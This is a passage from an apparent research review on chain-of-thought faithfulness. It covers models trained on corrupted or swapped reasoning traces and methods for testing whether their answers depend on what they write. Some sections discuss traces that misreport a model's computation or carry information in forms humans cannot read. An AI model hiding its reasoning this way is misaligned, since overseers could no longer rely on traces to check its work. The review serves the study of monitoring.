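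On MARCO, the same calculation gives the opposite link. Qwen answered correctly after only 7% of its correct traces but after 37% of its incorrect ones. For Llama, the figures are 5% and 40%. The questions probably differ in ways that affect the two scores separately, since finding the right paragraph is unlikely to have made the models worse at answering. For example, a question that asks for a description might have a paragraph that is easy to find but a long answer that rarely matches the reference closely.

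Many of the errors may also be harmless. A trace counts as correct only if both steps are right, and 71.5% of the Llama model's outputs on bAbI had a right answer after an incorrect trace. But the model can answer a question correctly without classifying it as "positional reasoning". In the Hasratyan example, the Qwen model trained on correct traces wrote the type as "equal" instead of "during" and then quoted the right sentence about the museum. The program counts this trace as wrong, although anyone who followed it would reach the right answer. In school mathematics, too, many of the clean model's failed traces contained errors that didn't change the result.

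None of these scores shows what a model would answer if someone replaced the fact it had quoted.

### Altered digits and reordered steps in long solutions

Li and colleagues corrupted much longer traces and used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 4,618 mathematics solutions written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Each solution begins with a long exploratory section and ends with a clean explanation and the answer. The table gives the trained models' average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

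| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits replaced | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 100% of steps deleted | 49.5% |
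| Steps inserted at the 100% setting | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than its content. Some of the score differences come from only a few problems. One of the four benchmarks, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, so each one changes the average by 0.8 points. Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered the average by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points.

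The results for altered digits are less surprising than they look, because the right digit remains the most common one in the training data. The researchers replaced digits with random ones from 0 to 9. At the 70% setting, 30% of digits are unchanged and another 7% are replaced with the same digit by chance, so the right digit appears 37% of the time, compared with 7% for each wrong digit. A model that matches these frequencies and can compute the right digit gives it the highest probability. If the model writes the most probable token, it could produce correct arithmetic after training on mostly wrong digits.

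At the 100% setting, the correct digit is only as common as each of the other nine, which would explain why accuracy drops abruptly from 62.0% to 2.7%. Such a low score also suggests that the researchers replaced digits in the final answers. If so, this experiment, unlike the question-answering study, doesn't pair corrupted traces with correct answers.

Shuffling, deleting and inserting steps changed only the exploratory section, not the clean explanation after it, so the model still learned to write a readable solution just before the answer. The model could use this second, shorter trace to reach the answer even if its exploratory section made no sense.

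Still, damage to the exploratory section had a large effect. Shuffling all the steps removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning, and inserting steps at the highest setting left the model 12 points worse than it was before fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a model trained on disordered steps writes disordered steps, which then lead to errors in the solution.

Testing that explanation would require looking at the steps the trained models wrote. Li and colleagues report accuracy, response length and counts of words such as "wait". After training with 67% of steps deleted, for example, the model's accuracy was 53.5%, slightly below the original model's, and its outputs were nine times as long and contained 45 times as many of these words. These measurements don't show whether a model reproduced the corruption or returned to correct reasoning, so the study is evidence about accuracy only.

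### Traces that end in wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also studied training on solutions with wrong answers. They used Gemma-2-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter model, to generate many attempts at each problem and sorted the attempts by final answer. They then trained smaller models on attempts with right answers, attempts with wrong answers, or solutions written by people.

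On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma-2-2B reached 17% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 19% after training on human solutions. Both reached 23% after training on generated solutions. For Gemma-2-2B, even training on generated attempts with wrong answers gave better scores than training on human solutions through most of training. These percentages are the highest test scores reached during training, so they are somewhat inflated.

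The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is that generated text is closer to what the smaller models would write anyway, so it is easier to learn from. As evidence, they cite the models' lower initial loss on generated solutions and an experiment in which human solutions became more useful after a language model paraphrased them. The second reason is that many attempts with wrong answers contain mostly sound steps.

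The second reason is easy to see in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 29. An attempt that ends with 8 × 3 − 5 = 19 has correct arithmetic and is one sign away from the solution, 8 × 3 + 5. The smaller models could solve almost no Countdown problems before training. Afterwards they scored as follows:

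| Model | Attempts with wrong answers | Attempts with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

The models learned something from wrong attempts, but about twice as much from correct ones. The finding that correctness matters less than expected therefore depends on comparing generated solutions with human ones, and the two differ in style as well as correctness.

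These data also differ from those in the question-answering study, where a false trace comes before a right answer, so training penalizes a model for relying on the trace. In the Countdown example, the wrong answer follows from the written steps. A model that relies on them predicts the training answer well, so training doesn't push it to ignore the trace. The same is true of Li and colleagues' solutions with wrong answers, at least when the mistake occurs in the written steps.

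Chandra and colleagues also added increasing amounts of completely flawed reasoning to find how much the models could tolerate before performance fell. They examined some traces qualitatively, but considered it impractical to check all the models' reasoning by hand. They scored the models on final answers, or on automatic tests for code. As in Li and colleagues' study, the results show how accurate the models became, but not what kind of steps came before the answers.

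### One planted error and a chance to correct it

A trace can also contain a false step and then correct it. In the MIT study *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to finish solutions that began with such a step. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write the first step with one subtle mistake, either in the calculation or in the reasoning. They instructed Qwen3-4B to correct any errors it noticed, and reinforcement learning rewarded it only for the right final answer.

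In one test problem, a square and a regular heptagon share a side, and the question asks for the angle between their other sides at a shared corner. The planted step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, when the correct formula is 180(n − 2)/n. The wrong formula makes the heptagon's angle 252° and the answer 360 − 90 − 252 = 18°. The correct answer is 990/7 degrees, or about 141°.

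The researchers compared a model trained on both clean and flawed beginnings with one trained the same way on clean problems only. Each score is the share of 100 test problems the model solved.

| Model | Ordinary problems | Problems with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean problems | 41% | 19% |
| Trained on clean and flawed beginnings | 41% | 24% |

Before this training, the model solved 20% of the problems with a planted error. Amjith and colleagues argue that training on flawed beginnings improves recovery, and that ordinary training makes a model slightly easier to mislead. The first conclusion rests on a difference of only five problems and the second on a difference of one, while the standard error of each score is about four percentage points.

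The much larger gap between the two columns suggests that the model's answers depend heavily on the trace it continues from. If the two sets of problems are about equally hard, one false step at the beginning eliminated more than half of the clean-trained model's correct answers.

Right answers after a planted error aren't good evidence of independence either. Suppose the model writes that the formula is wrong, replaces it with the correct one, recalculates the heptagon's angle and answers 990/7. A program that stops at the first error would count this as a right answer after an invalid trace, even though the written correction leads directly to the answer. It would be better evidence of independence if the model left the wrong formula in place, calculated an angle of 252° and still answered 990/7. Amjith and colleagues' accuracy scores count both outputs as successes.

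## How dependence between trace and answer is measured

Besides measuring final-answer accuracy, researchers count how often valid traces and correct answers occur together, compare models that write traces with models that don't, or change a trace and see whether the answer changes. Changing the trace is the most direct test, but researchers have rarely used it on models trained on corrupted traces.

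### Counting valid traces and correct answers

The simplest method is to sort a model's outputs into four groups. Puduppully and colleagues report the number of outputs in each group for their clean model on iGSM problems with 23 operations, eight more than the longest training problems had.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 | 93.7% |
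| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 | 31.8% |
| All traces | 2,376 | 1,720 | 58.0% |

If validity had nothing to do with correctness, accuracy would be about 58% in both of the first two rows. The correlation between the two properties is

(1,626 × 1,611 − 109 × 750) / √(1,735 × 2,361 × 2,376 × 1,720) ≈ 0.62

A value of 1 would mean that correct answers follow all valid traces and no invalid ones, and 0 would mean no association between validity and correctness. So although 31.6% of the correct answers follow an invalid trace, a trace's validity is still a good guide to whether its answer is right.

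Puduppully and colleagues state that this correlation drops as problems get longer. The correlation calculated from their counts falls modestly, from 0.69 at 20 and 21 operations to 0.64 at 22 and 0.62 at 23. At 15 operations it is only 0.59, but that figure is imprecise because the model wrote just 49 invalid traces at that length.

Accuracy after an invalid trace barely changes between twenty and twenty-three operations, going from 31.6% to 31.8%, while the share of traces that are invalid rises from 19.8% to 57.6%. The increase in the share of correct answers that follow invalid traces, from 7.5% to 31.6%, therefore comes mostly from the model writing more invalid traces, and is not evidence that its answers depend less on its traces.

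Counts like these can mislead because, as with mazes, hard problems can produce a correlation without any dependence, and harmless errors can hide dependence. Wang, Alazali and Zhong add that ordinary output covers very few of the possible cases. In their arithmetic task, the rewritten number and the answer can each take 97 values, so each problem has 9,409 possible combinations, only one of which is consistent. If a model nearly always writes that one, its output doesn't show how it would respond to the others.

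The method cannot measure dependence in swapped-trace models. On the mixed iGSM test, the swapped-trace model gave about 3,346 correct answers and 750 wrong ones, all after invalid traces. Because the row for valid traces is empty, the correlation formula gives zero divided by zero. The same happens with the model trained with 30% of its sentences shuffled, which probably does use what it writes, so the method cannot distinguish it from a model that ignores its traces.

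Researchers could measure a property that varies, such as whether the answer equals the last number in the trace. If the two matched more often than expected by chance, the model might be copying that number. But chance matches would be common in iGSM because so many of its values are 0.

### Testing for statistical independence

Bhambri and colleagues applied a chi-squared test to their models trained on incorrect traces. The test compares each count in a four-cell table with the count expected if trace validity and answer correctness were unrelated. In the iGSM table above, the expected number of valid traces with correct answers is about 1,006, and the actual number is 1,626. To get the chi-squared statistic, one squares the difference between the actual and expected counts in each cell, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The statistic is about 1,576 for that table.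 If the two properties were unrelated, it would be below 3.841 in 95% of samples.

Bhambri and colleagues obtained 0.34 for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.93 for Llama-3.2-1B. They conclude that "the null hypothesis is correct", meaning that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent.

A low chi-squared value can't establish that answers are independent of traces. It means the data are compatible with independence, but they may be equally compatible with a link that matters in practice. Bhambri and colleagues don't state which data set they used. If it was CoTemp QA, which has 950 test questions, at most 179 of Llama's traces were correct, because Llama named the right question type in 18.8% of its outputs. With 179 correct traces, a statistic of 2.93 corresponds to a difference of 7 percentage points in answer accuracy between correct and incorrect traces. With fewer correct traces, the difference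 would be larger.

The result also depends on sample size. Once trained on correct traces, Qwen answered CoTemp QA questions correctly after 57% of its correct traces and 49% of the others. The same test gives about 6.6 for these results, which is above the threshold, so it rejects independence even though the correlation is only 0.08. To argue that a link is negligible, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

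After training on incorrect traces, neither model quoted the right facts on bAbI. If a correct trace needs both steps right, the test would have no correct traces to compare on that dataset, which is the same problem that affects the counts for swapped-trace models.

Even if a study showed precisely that the marks a checker gives to traces and answers are statistically independent, the answers could still depend on the content of the traces. For example, a checker may mark a trace incorrect only because its question type is wrong, though the trace contains the quotation from which the model copied its answer.

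### Comparing with a model that writes no trace

Comparing a model with a no-trace baseline measures how much it gains or loses overall from training on traces and then writing them. Researchers have made this comparison for every main kind of corruption, with very different results. Swapped traces raised the accuracy of small maze models from 10.0% to 83.3%, lowered accuracy on iGSM from 87.6% to 81.7%, and made little difference to Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes.

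Equal accuracy between models doesn't show that the trace is irrelevant to the answer. On iGSM problems with four operations, the clean model, the swapped-trace model and the no-trace baseline all score 100%. These problems are easy enough to solve with or without a trace, so every one of the clean model's answers might still depend on its trace.

Average accuracy can also be similar with and without a trace because effects on individual problems cancel out. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers have released versions from successive training stages. One version came from just after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points compared with asking for the answer alone, a difference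 too small to distinguish from no effect. But its answers changed from wrong to right on 32 of the 312 problems and from right to wrong on 40. Some of those changes may be random variation between responses, and the difference in average accuracy can't show how many.

A gap is evidence about training, but it has several possible causes. Training on traces changes the network's parameters, writing a trace gives the network more positions in which to compute, and the words and numbers in the trace may help or mislead it. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeated filler tokens did nearly as well as written reasoning on a synthetic task that a network can split into parallel parts, so a gain can occur even when the text has no content. A loss is also ambiguous. The swapped-trace iGSM model might be answering from the problem alone after less effective training, or the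 irrelevant numbers might sometimes interfere with its answers.

Comparing a single trained model's answers with and without its trace would remove differences due to training. But if the model was only trained to answer after writing a trace, it may fail without one for that reason alone. Giving it a different trace avoids this problem.

### Replacing or cutting short the trace

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, argues that if a model depends on its steps, changing a step that should affect the solution should predictably affect the answer. Predictability matters because an answer that changes to the value implied by the new step is much better evidence that the model used the step than an answer that merely gets worse.

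Dalton ran a test of this kind on 100 addition problems, giving each of two Olmo versions a previously written trace, or part of one, and asking for the answer. One version had learned only from example responses, while a later one had also had reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Neither was trained on deliberately corrupted data.

| Reasoning before the answer | Trained on examples | After reinforcement learning |
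|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| First two-thirds of its own trace | 19% | 17% |
| All of its own trace | 89% | 95% |

In 10 cases, the earlier version's trace led to a wrong answer, although both versions could solve the problem without any reasoning. When Dalton supplied these traces, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer in all 10. The later version repeated it in 7 and gave the correct answer in the other 3. With only 10 problems, the difference between the versions could easily be chance, but the results show that a model can follow a trace to a wrong answer even when it can solve the problem without reasoning.

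Olmo could compute the sum directly, but its answer still followed the written reasoning, which is the reverse of what people often suspect of models trained on corrupted traces. A high no-trace score is therefore not evidence that a model's answers are independent of its traces.

The middle row of the table shows that cutting traces short can be misleading. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to below 20% when the trace stopped two-thirds of the way through, yet the model can't have needed the missing third to add the numbers. Dalton suggests, about a similar experiment, that an unfinished trace steers the model towards intermediate quantities, so it might give the sum of one column as its final answer. The partial trace influences the answer, but the fall in accuracy overstates how much the model needs the rest.

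Traces often state the answer before the model gives it, which also complicates measurement. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports two edits to traces on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The models could still see the paragraphs while they answered. One edit replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, and the other deleted a step.

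| Model | Correct answers lost after replacing the stated answer | Answers that matched the inserted title | Correct answers lost after deleting a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 29.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.7% | 38.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 30.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% | 27.5% | 5.4% |

In all four models, replacing the answer stated in the trace changed far more final answers than deleting a step did. Much of the dependence therefore seems to be on the stated answer, which the model can copy without using the reasoning that led to it. Many of the changed answers didn't match the title inserted in its place, so the edit sometimes disrupted the model's answer without redirecting it to the new title. Paraphrasing the trace changed few answers, so rewording alone can't explain the effect.

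It also matters whether the model can keep writing after an edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited traces from nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved. They made seven kinds of change at five points in each trace, then sampled eight continuations. One kind replaced a step with the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic, which is much like swapping the whole trace on a smaller scale.

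The models, especially the larger ones, usually recovered from the edits and still got the right answer. But they did so by writing more, often starting with an expression of doubt, and random or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of traces. The answer may have depended entirely on this new reasoning. An unchanged answer is evidence of independence from the edited trace only if the model has to answer immediately after it.

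The clearest test of models trained on deliberately corrupted steps comes from Wang, Alazali and Zhong, who changed the steps written by small arithmetic networks and used the non-flip rate to measure the effect on the answers. They had corrupted the training data with a single random number in a one-step trace, so we can't tell from their results what happens when the whole trace comes from another problem.

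### The drop in the answer's probability

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. If an edit lowers the probability of the original answer from 90% to 60%, that answer is still the most likely one. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure the change in probability instead. For question q, original trace r, original answer a and a trace r′ with step i changed, the score is

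s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

A score of 0 means the edit made no difference. A fall in the original answer's probability from 90% to 60% gives a score of 0.41, and a score of 1 means that answer has become about 2.7 times less likely.

Swaroop and colleagues replace a step in the trace with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject area, reworded to match the trace's style. They calculate the score in three ways. In the main version, the model rewrites all the steps after the new one. In the static version, the later steps stay the same. In the truncation version, they remove the step and everything after it. The table gives average scores for models that the researchers had fine-tuned on answers alone and then asked to reason step by step. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

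| Model and benchmark | Later steps rewritten | Later steps kept | Trace cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The three versions measure different things. Suppose the baker's trace loses "4 × 6 = 24" but keeps "24 − 9 = 15. 15 + 5 = 20." A model that copies the last number would still answer 20, so keeping the later steps can hide dependence on the trace as a whole. If the model rewrites those steps, it can restore what was lost. Cutting the trace off removes the stated result but leaves the kind of unfinished text that misled Olmo.

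*LIFT* uses a training method close to training on corrupted traces. It fine-tunes models on traces that contain an irrelevant fact, and appends the correct answer to those the fact disrupted most. After this training, Mistral's main score on GSM8K rose from 1.16 to 1.71 and its static score from 1.10 to 1.63, while its accuracy fell from 50% to 41%. Its dependence on the steps therefore increased, although one might expect training on disrupted traces followed by correct answers to reduce it.

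The training may explain this. The loss covered only the text after the irrelevant fact, so the models learned to continue from a disrupted step but not to write one. The researchers also selected examples in which the disruption had already made the original answer less likely. Both choices favour models that follow the written trace. A model trained on swapped traces instead learns to produce the whole irrelevant trace, and following it nearly always leads to the wrong answer.

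### Evidence from inside the network

If a model has computed its answer before it starts to write, researchers may be able to read that answer from its internal state. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They averaged each model's internal state at the last token before the trace, separately for questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no". They then used the difference between the two averages as a probe on new questions.

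A probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. On questions about anachronisms, AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. On logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy the most, AUC was between 0.688 and 0.878.

A model can settle on an answer before writing a trace and still change it when given a different trace. When the researchers replaced the trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a trace containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half the answers on anachronisms changed in every model, even though the models didn't need their own traces for these questions and the probe could predict their answers almost perfectly in advance.

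Cox and colleagues also pushed the network's internal state in the direction the probe had found, which often reversed the answer. In one example, the model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave an answer consistent with that claim. The reversals show that the direction has a causal effect on the answer, but they applied the push throughout both the trace and the answer. The false statement could have led to the new answer, so the experiment doesn't establish that the answer didn't depend on the trace.

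A probe of a swapped-trace model might detect the answer 11 before the model writes anything about canned peas. That would mean the model calculated the answer before writing the trace. A failed probe would be harder to interpret, because the model could still be working on the problem while it writes irrelevant text.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, examine the routes by which information reaches the answer. They ask for three properties in a trace. It is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the problem adds no information about the answer once the trace is known, and necessary if the answer causally depends on it. They point out that necessity can't be determined from transcripts alone.

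For completeness and necessity, they block attention, the mechanism by which a network reads from earlier positions, and calculate how far the answer probabilities move:

direct effect of the problem = KL(p(answer | problem, trace) ‖ p(answer | trace))

necessity of the trace = KL(p(answer | problem, trace) ‖ p(answer | problem))

A skip-step model should score high on the first measure and near zero on the second. The researchers also use gradients, which measure how strongly tiny changes at each position affect the answer, and compare the total for the problem with the total for the trace.

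The researchers checked these measures on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they counted Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The gradient measures ranked the models in the same order, but the attention-blocking measure of necessity reversed it, and the researchers conclude that this measure is unreliable on its own. Their criterion for faithfulness is also open to question, since a model that acknowledges hints more often doesn't necessarily depend more on its trace for its answers.

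Blocking attention to a single step can also miss dependence if the trace contains the same information elsewhere. In Dalton's addition problems, blocking the step that used a carried digit disrupted answers about as much as blocking a random step. Blocking both that step and the step that produced the carry disrupted answers significantly more than blocking a random pair, at least in the version trained with reinforcement learning.

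Attention blocking and text replacement test different things. While a network writes a trace about one topic, its internal states at those positions can also hold calculations about another. Replacing the trace changes the text but lets the network repeat those calculations. Blocking attention to the trace stops the network from using either the text or the calculations when it answers.

### The missing experiment

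No published study appears to have given a model trained on swapped traces a different trace at test time, or blocked its access to the trace it wrote. Either experiment could be run without new training, because Puduppully and colleagues have released their iGSM models.

A researcher would first record the swapped-trace model's probabilities for all 23 possible answers after its own trace, then keep the problem but substitute another trace and require an immediate answer. Problems with up to seven operations would be the most useful, since the model solves at least 82% of them at each length. Most of its answers to much longer problems are probably guesses.

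The substitute traces should vary widely. The model's own traces may be too similar for a fair test, because it always writes the most probable text, and replacing one list of zeros with another changes little. Traces from the iGSM generator would have different numbers and endings. They would also be familiar to the model, which saw problems paired with random traces throughout its training. This makes swapped-trace models better suited to the test than normally trained models, which might make errors simply because a trace from another problem is a strange input.

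A second part of the experiment would prevent the network from reading the trace when it answers.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers stay the same in both parts | The answers don't depend on the trace |
| Answers survive new traces but not blocked attention | The network computes at the trace's positions, but the text there doesn't matter |
| Answers change to the last number in the new trace | The model copies from its trace, although training penalized this |
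| Answers get worse without matching the new trace | The text interferes with the answer or carries information in a form that people can't read |

According to the loss argument, a new trace will not change the answer. This experiment could support that prediction much more strongly than a chi-squared test can support independence. If none of 4,096 answers changed, the true rate of change for traces of that kind would very probably be below 0.1%. Blocking attention to the trace would give less certain results, because the network has never run without access to those positions.

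Researchers could use the clean model to check whether the method can detect dependence. In the manatee problem, they could change the number of organs per manatee from 16 to 17, stop the trace there and ask for the answer. A model that uses the written value would calculate 21 × 17 and answer 12, while one that works from the problem would answer 14. The number 12 doesn't appear in the shortened trace, so the model couldn't have copied it from there. In the model trained with 30% of sentences shuffled, changing a number inside the unreadable block would test whether the later steps take their starting values from that block.

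The same test on mazes could explain the rise from 10.0% to 83.3%. If the swapped-trace model solved just as many mazes when given any other search record, the record's content would not have caused the gain. Repeating the test after reinforcement learning would show whether rewarding correct paths had made the answers depend on the record.

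## Does a wrong trace before a right answer show unfaithful reasoning?

Until someone changes these models' traces at test time, the case that they reason unfaithfully rests on their ordinary output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind of output. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 16 cm, although the correct length is 13 cm. Later it adds 5, 12 and 13 without mentioning the change and answers 30 cm, whereas using 16 would have given 33 cm.

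The argument from such cases has four steps:

1. The trace states steps that do not lead to the answer.
2. The model gives the right answer anyway.
3. So the answer came from a computation that the trace does not report.
4. So the trace is unfaithful.

The first two steps are observations, which a program can check if it knows the correct solution. The last two are inferences.

Even the triangle example supports less than it seems to. The correct 13 appears in the trace before the answer, so the model may have taken 30 straight from its last written sum. The trace leaves out how 16 became 13. It therefore omits a computation, but the answer may still depend on what the model wrote. Barez and colleagues accept this. They call the pattern silent error correction and judge it against four conditions for a faithful trace:

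| Condition | Meaning | Silent error correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would affect the conclusion | Fails |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion results from the written reasoning | May hold |
| Completeness | The trace includes every critical causal factor | Fails |
| Soundness | The steps are correct reasoning | Fails |

If soundness is necessary for faithfulness, every invalid trace is unfaithful by definition and the argument isn't needed. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They call the four conditions jointly necessary, but also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly. The second view better fits the ordinary meaning of faithfulness, since a trace can accurately report mistaken reasoning.

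Wang, Alazali and Zhong also answer the question by definition at first. Under their consistency-based definition, every wrong step is unfaithful, whatever the final answer. They point out that this definition can't separate step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards, and they prefer to change the step and check whether the answer changes with it.

### Wrong steps that still lead to the answer

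A trace can be invalid because of a harmless error and still accurately report the model's computation. Puduppully and colleagues give an example from their clean model about two national parks. The model miscounts the animals in the first park as 15 instead of 6. The second park has 5 more zebra paddocks than the first park has animals, and its number of cheetah runs is 9 times the difference between those two numbers. The difference is 5 whatever the animal count is, so the answer is 9 × 5 = 45, or 22 modulo 23. The checking program rejects the trace, but a person who followed it would also get 22, so the model may have done exactly what it wrote, including the mistake.

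One can repair the argument by counting only traces whose steps, followed as written, lead to a different answer or to no answer. Finding these traces requires a program that carries the written values through to the end. The maze checker stops at the first error, so we can't use its results to identify them.

In the arithmetic chains of Wang, Alazali and Zhong, the written step is a subtraction, d − c, and different values of d always give different answers modulo 97. If a model writes the wrong d but copies c correctly, subtracting correctly gives a wrong answer. A right answer is then good evidence that the model used something other than the written step.

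It's harder to interpret a trace that uses the wrong quantity when the right one has the same value. In another of Puduppully and colleagues' problems, the model should add 7 to the number of organs per owl. The trace adds 7 to the number of cells per owl, and both numbers are 0. The model may have used the number of cells, in which case the trace faithfully reports a mistake, or it may have used the number of organs and written the wrong letter, in which case the trace misreports a correct step. The output would be the same either way, so the text alone can't show whether the trace is faithful. Of the clean model's 750 invalid traces before right answers on problems with 23 operations, 234 involve a coincidence like this.

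Critics can therefore object that a strict checker counts any slip as a failure of reasoning. But strictness has a practical use. Just over half of those 750 traces are readable, define every name before using it and contain correct arithmetic, and they fail only when the program compares them with the problem. Someone who uses traces to check a model's work needs to know that a plausible derivation can be wrong, even if it accurately records what the model did. This is a reason to measure validity, which is all that Puduppully and colleagues claim. They don't claim to have measured faithfulness.

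The argument also requires the model to answer correctly more often than it would by guessing. Luck can't explain the swapped-trace model's success on short word problems, but it could explain most of its right answers on the longest ones. A single right answer after a useless trace is weak evidence, so the argument needs success rates over many problems.

### Results that a reader cannot see

A wrong trace before a right answer shows that the answer came from an unreported computation only if the network uses the written tokens the way a reader would expect. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *State over Tokens*. They compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helps in the next interval,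 perhaps in private shorthand, and an observer could easily misread it. Levy and colleagues likewise regard a trace as the state of a computation, meaning the information that one round leaves for the next.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first can be calculated from all the earlier ones, so a program could write down the first five and use them to get 42. It could instead add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Every written number would be wrong if taken at face value, but the program would still report the right answer, 42, and that answer would depend entirely on what it had written.

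A model can therefore write a wrong trace and still depend on it completely for its answer. The trace still fails as an explanation, because it can mislead a reader into thinking that 24 is the fifth Catalan number. Levy and colleagues also conclude that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation.

Even the unaltered list, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, leaves out the multiplications and additions that produce 42, though every number in it is correct. If leaving out part of the computation made a trace unfaithful, every trace would be unfaithful, valid or not. Barez and colleagues avoid this result by requiring only that a trace include the causally important factors. A wrong step doesn't by itself show that one of those factors is missing.

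Even if we view traces as state, some traces may carry no useful information. The network's input always includes the original problem, so the network can work from the problem and ignore the trace. Levy and colleagues write that changing the state changes the later process, but a changed process can still end in the same answer.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, show that a model can use intermediate results in a form that people can't read. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply large numbers and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. When they removed all the words from the traces, leaving only numbers and symbols, accuracy stayed about as high. They then replaced each intermediate result with a single vector, a list of zeros and ones that encodes its digits, and added layers to the network for reading and writing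 these vectors. Accuracy stayed almost the same on multiplication but fell by 9% on one size of grid.

The researchers designed this code and trained the network to use it. The experiment shows that a network can use unreadable results in place of readable ones, but not that a model will develop such a code on its own.

Zhu and colleagues also altered single numbers in ordinary, readable traces. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7, the product changed from 59,451 to 59,471, so the model had used the false digit. In another example, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, and the product stayed correct. The model seems to have copied 7,967, a shortcut it often took when multiplying by 0 or 1. A model can depend on one written number and ignore another, so judging a whole trace as faithful or unfaithful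 may be too coarse.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test for hidden information in a trace. A researcher paraphrases the trace, keeping its meaning to a human reader the same, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If the model relied on something in the exact wording, the paraphrase will probably destroy it and accuracy will fall. Accuracy can also fall because the new wording is unfamiliar, so in one version of the test the researcher first trains the model briefly on paraphrased traces. The test doesn't work on a block of shuffled tokens, because it has no meaning to preserve.

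### Whether a trace is a report at all

A text can be an unfaithful report only if it is some kind of report. In the conference version of their position paper, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, deny that people should read traces this way. They accept that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but argue that this "may be accidental" and that users can't rely on it when they decide whether to trust an answer. They tentatively suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes success more likely:

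P(correct answer | problem and added text) > P(correct answer | problem)

This formula doesn't require the added text to be true, relevant or readable. If a trace does only what the formula describes, it is odd to call it unfaithful, just as it would be odd to call a vocal exercise an inaccurate account of the song it helps a singer perform.

The formula fits the results for small maze models better than those for school mathematics, where swapped traces lowered accuracy. Neither set of results tests the formula directly, because it compares one model's success with and without the text.

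Barez and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that people do use traces as reports. They collected 1,000 preprints on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o sort them by how they used traces. In 21.7% of the preprints, the method or a safety argument relied on the trace as an account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o worked from excerpts, but the practice is clearly common. Calling a trace unfaithful can then be a way of criticizing this use, whatever role the trace plays inside the model.

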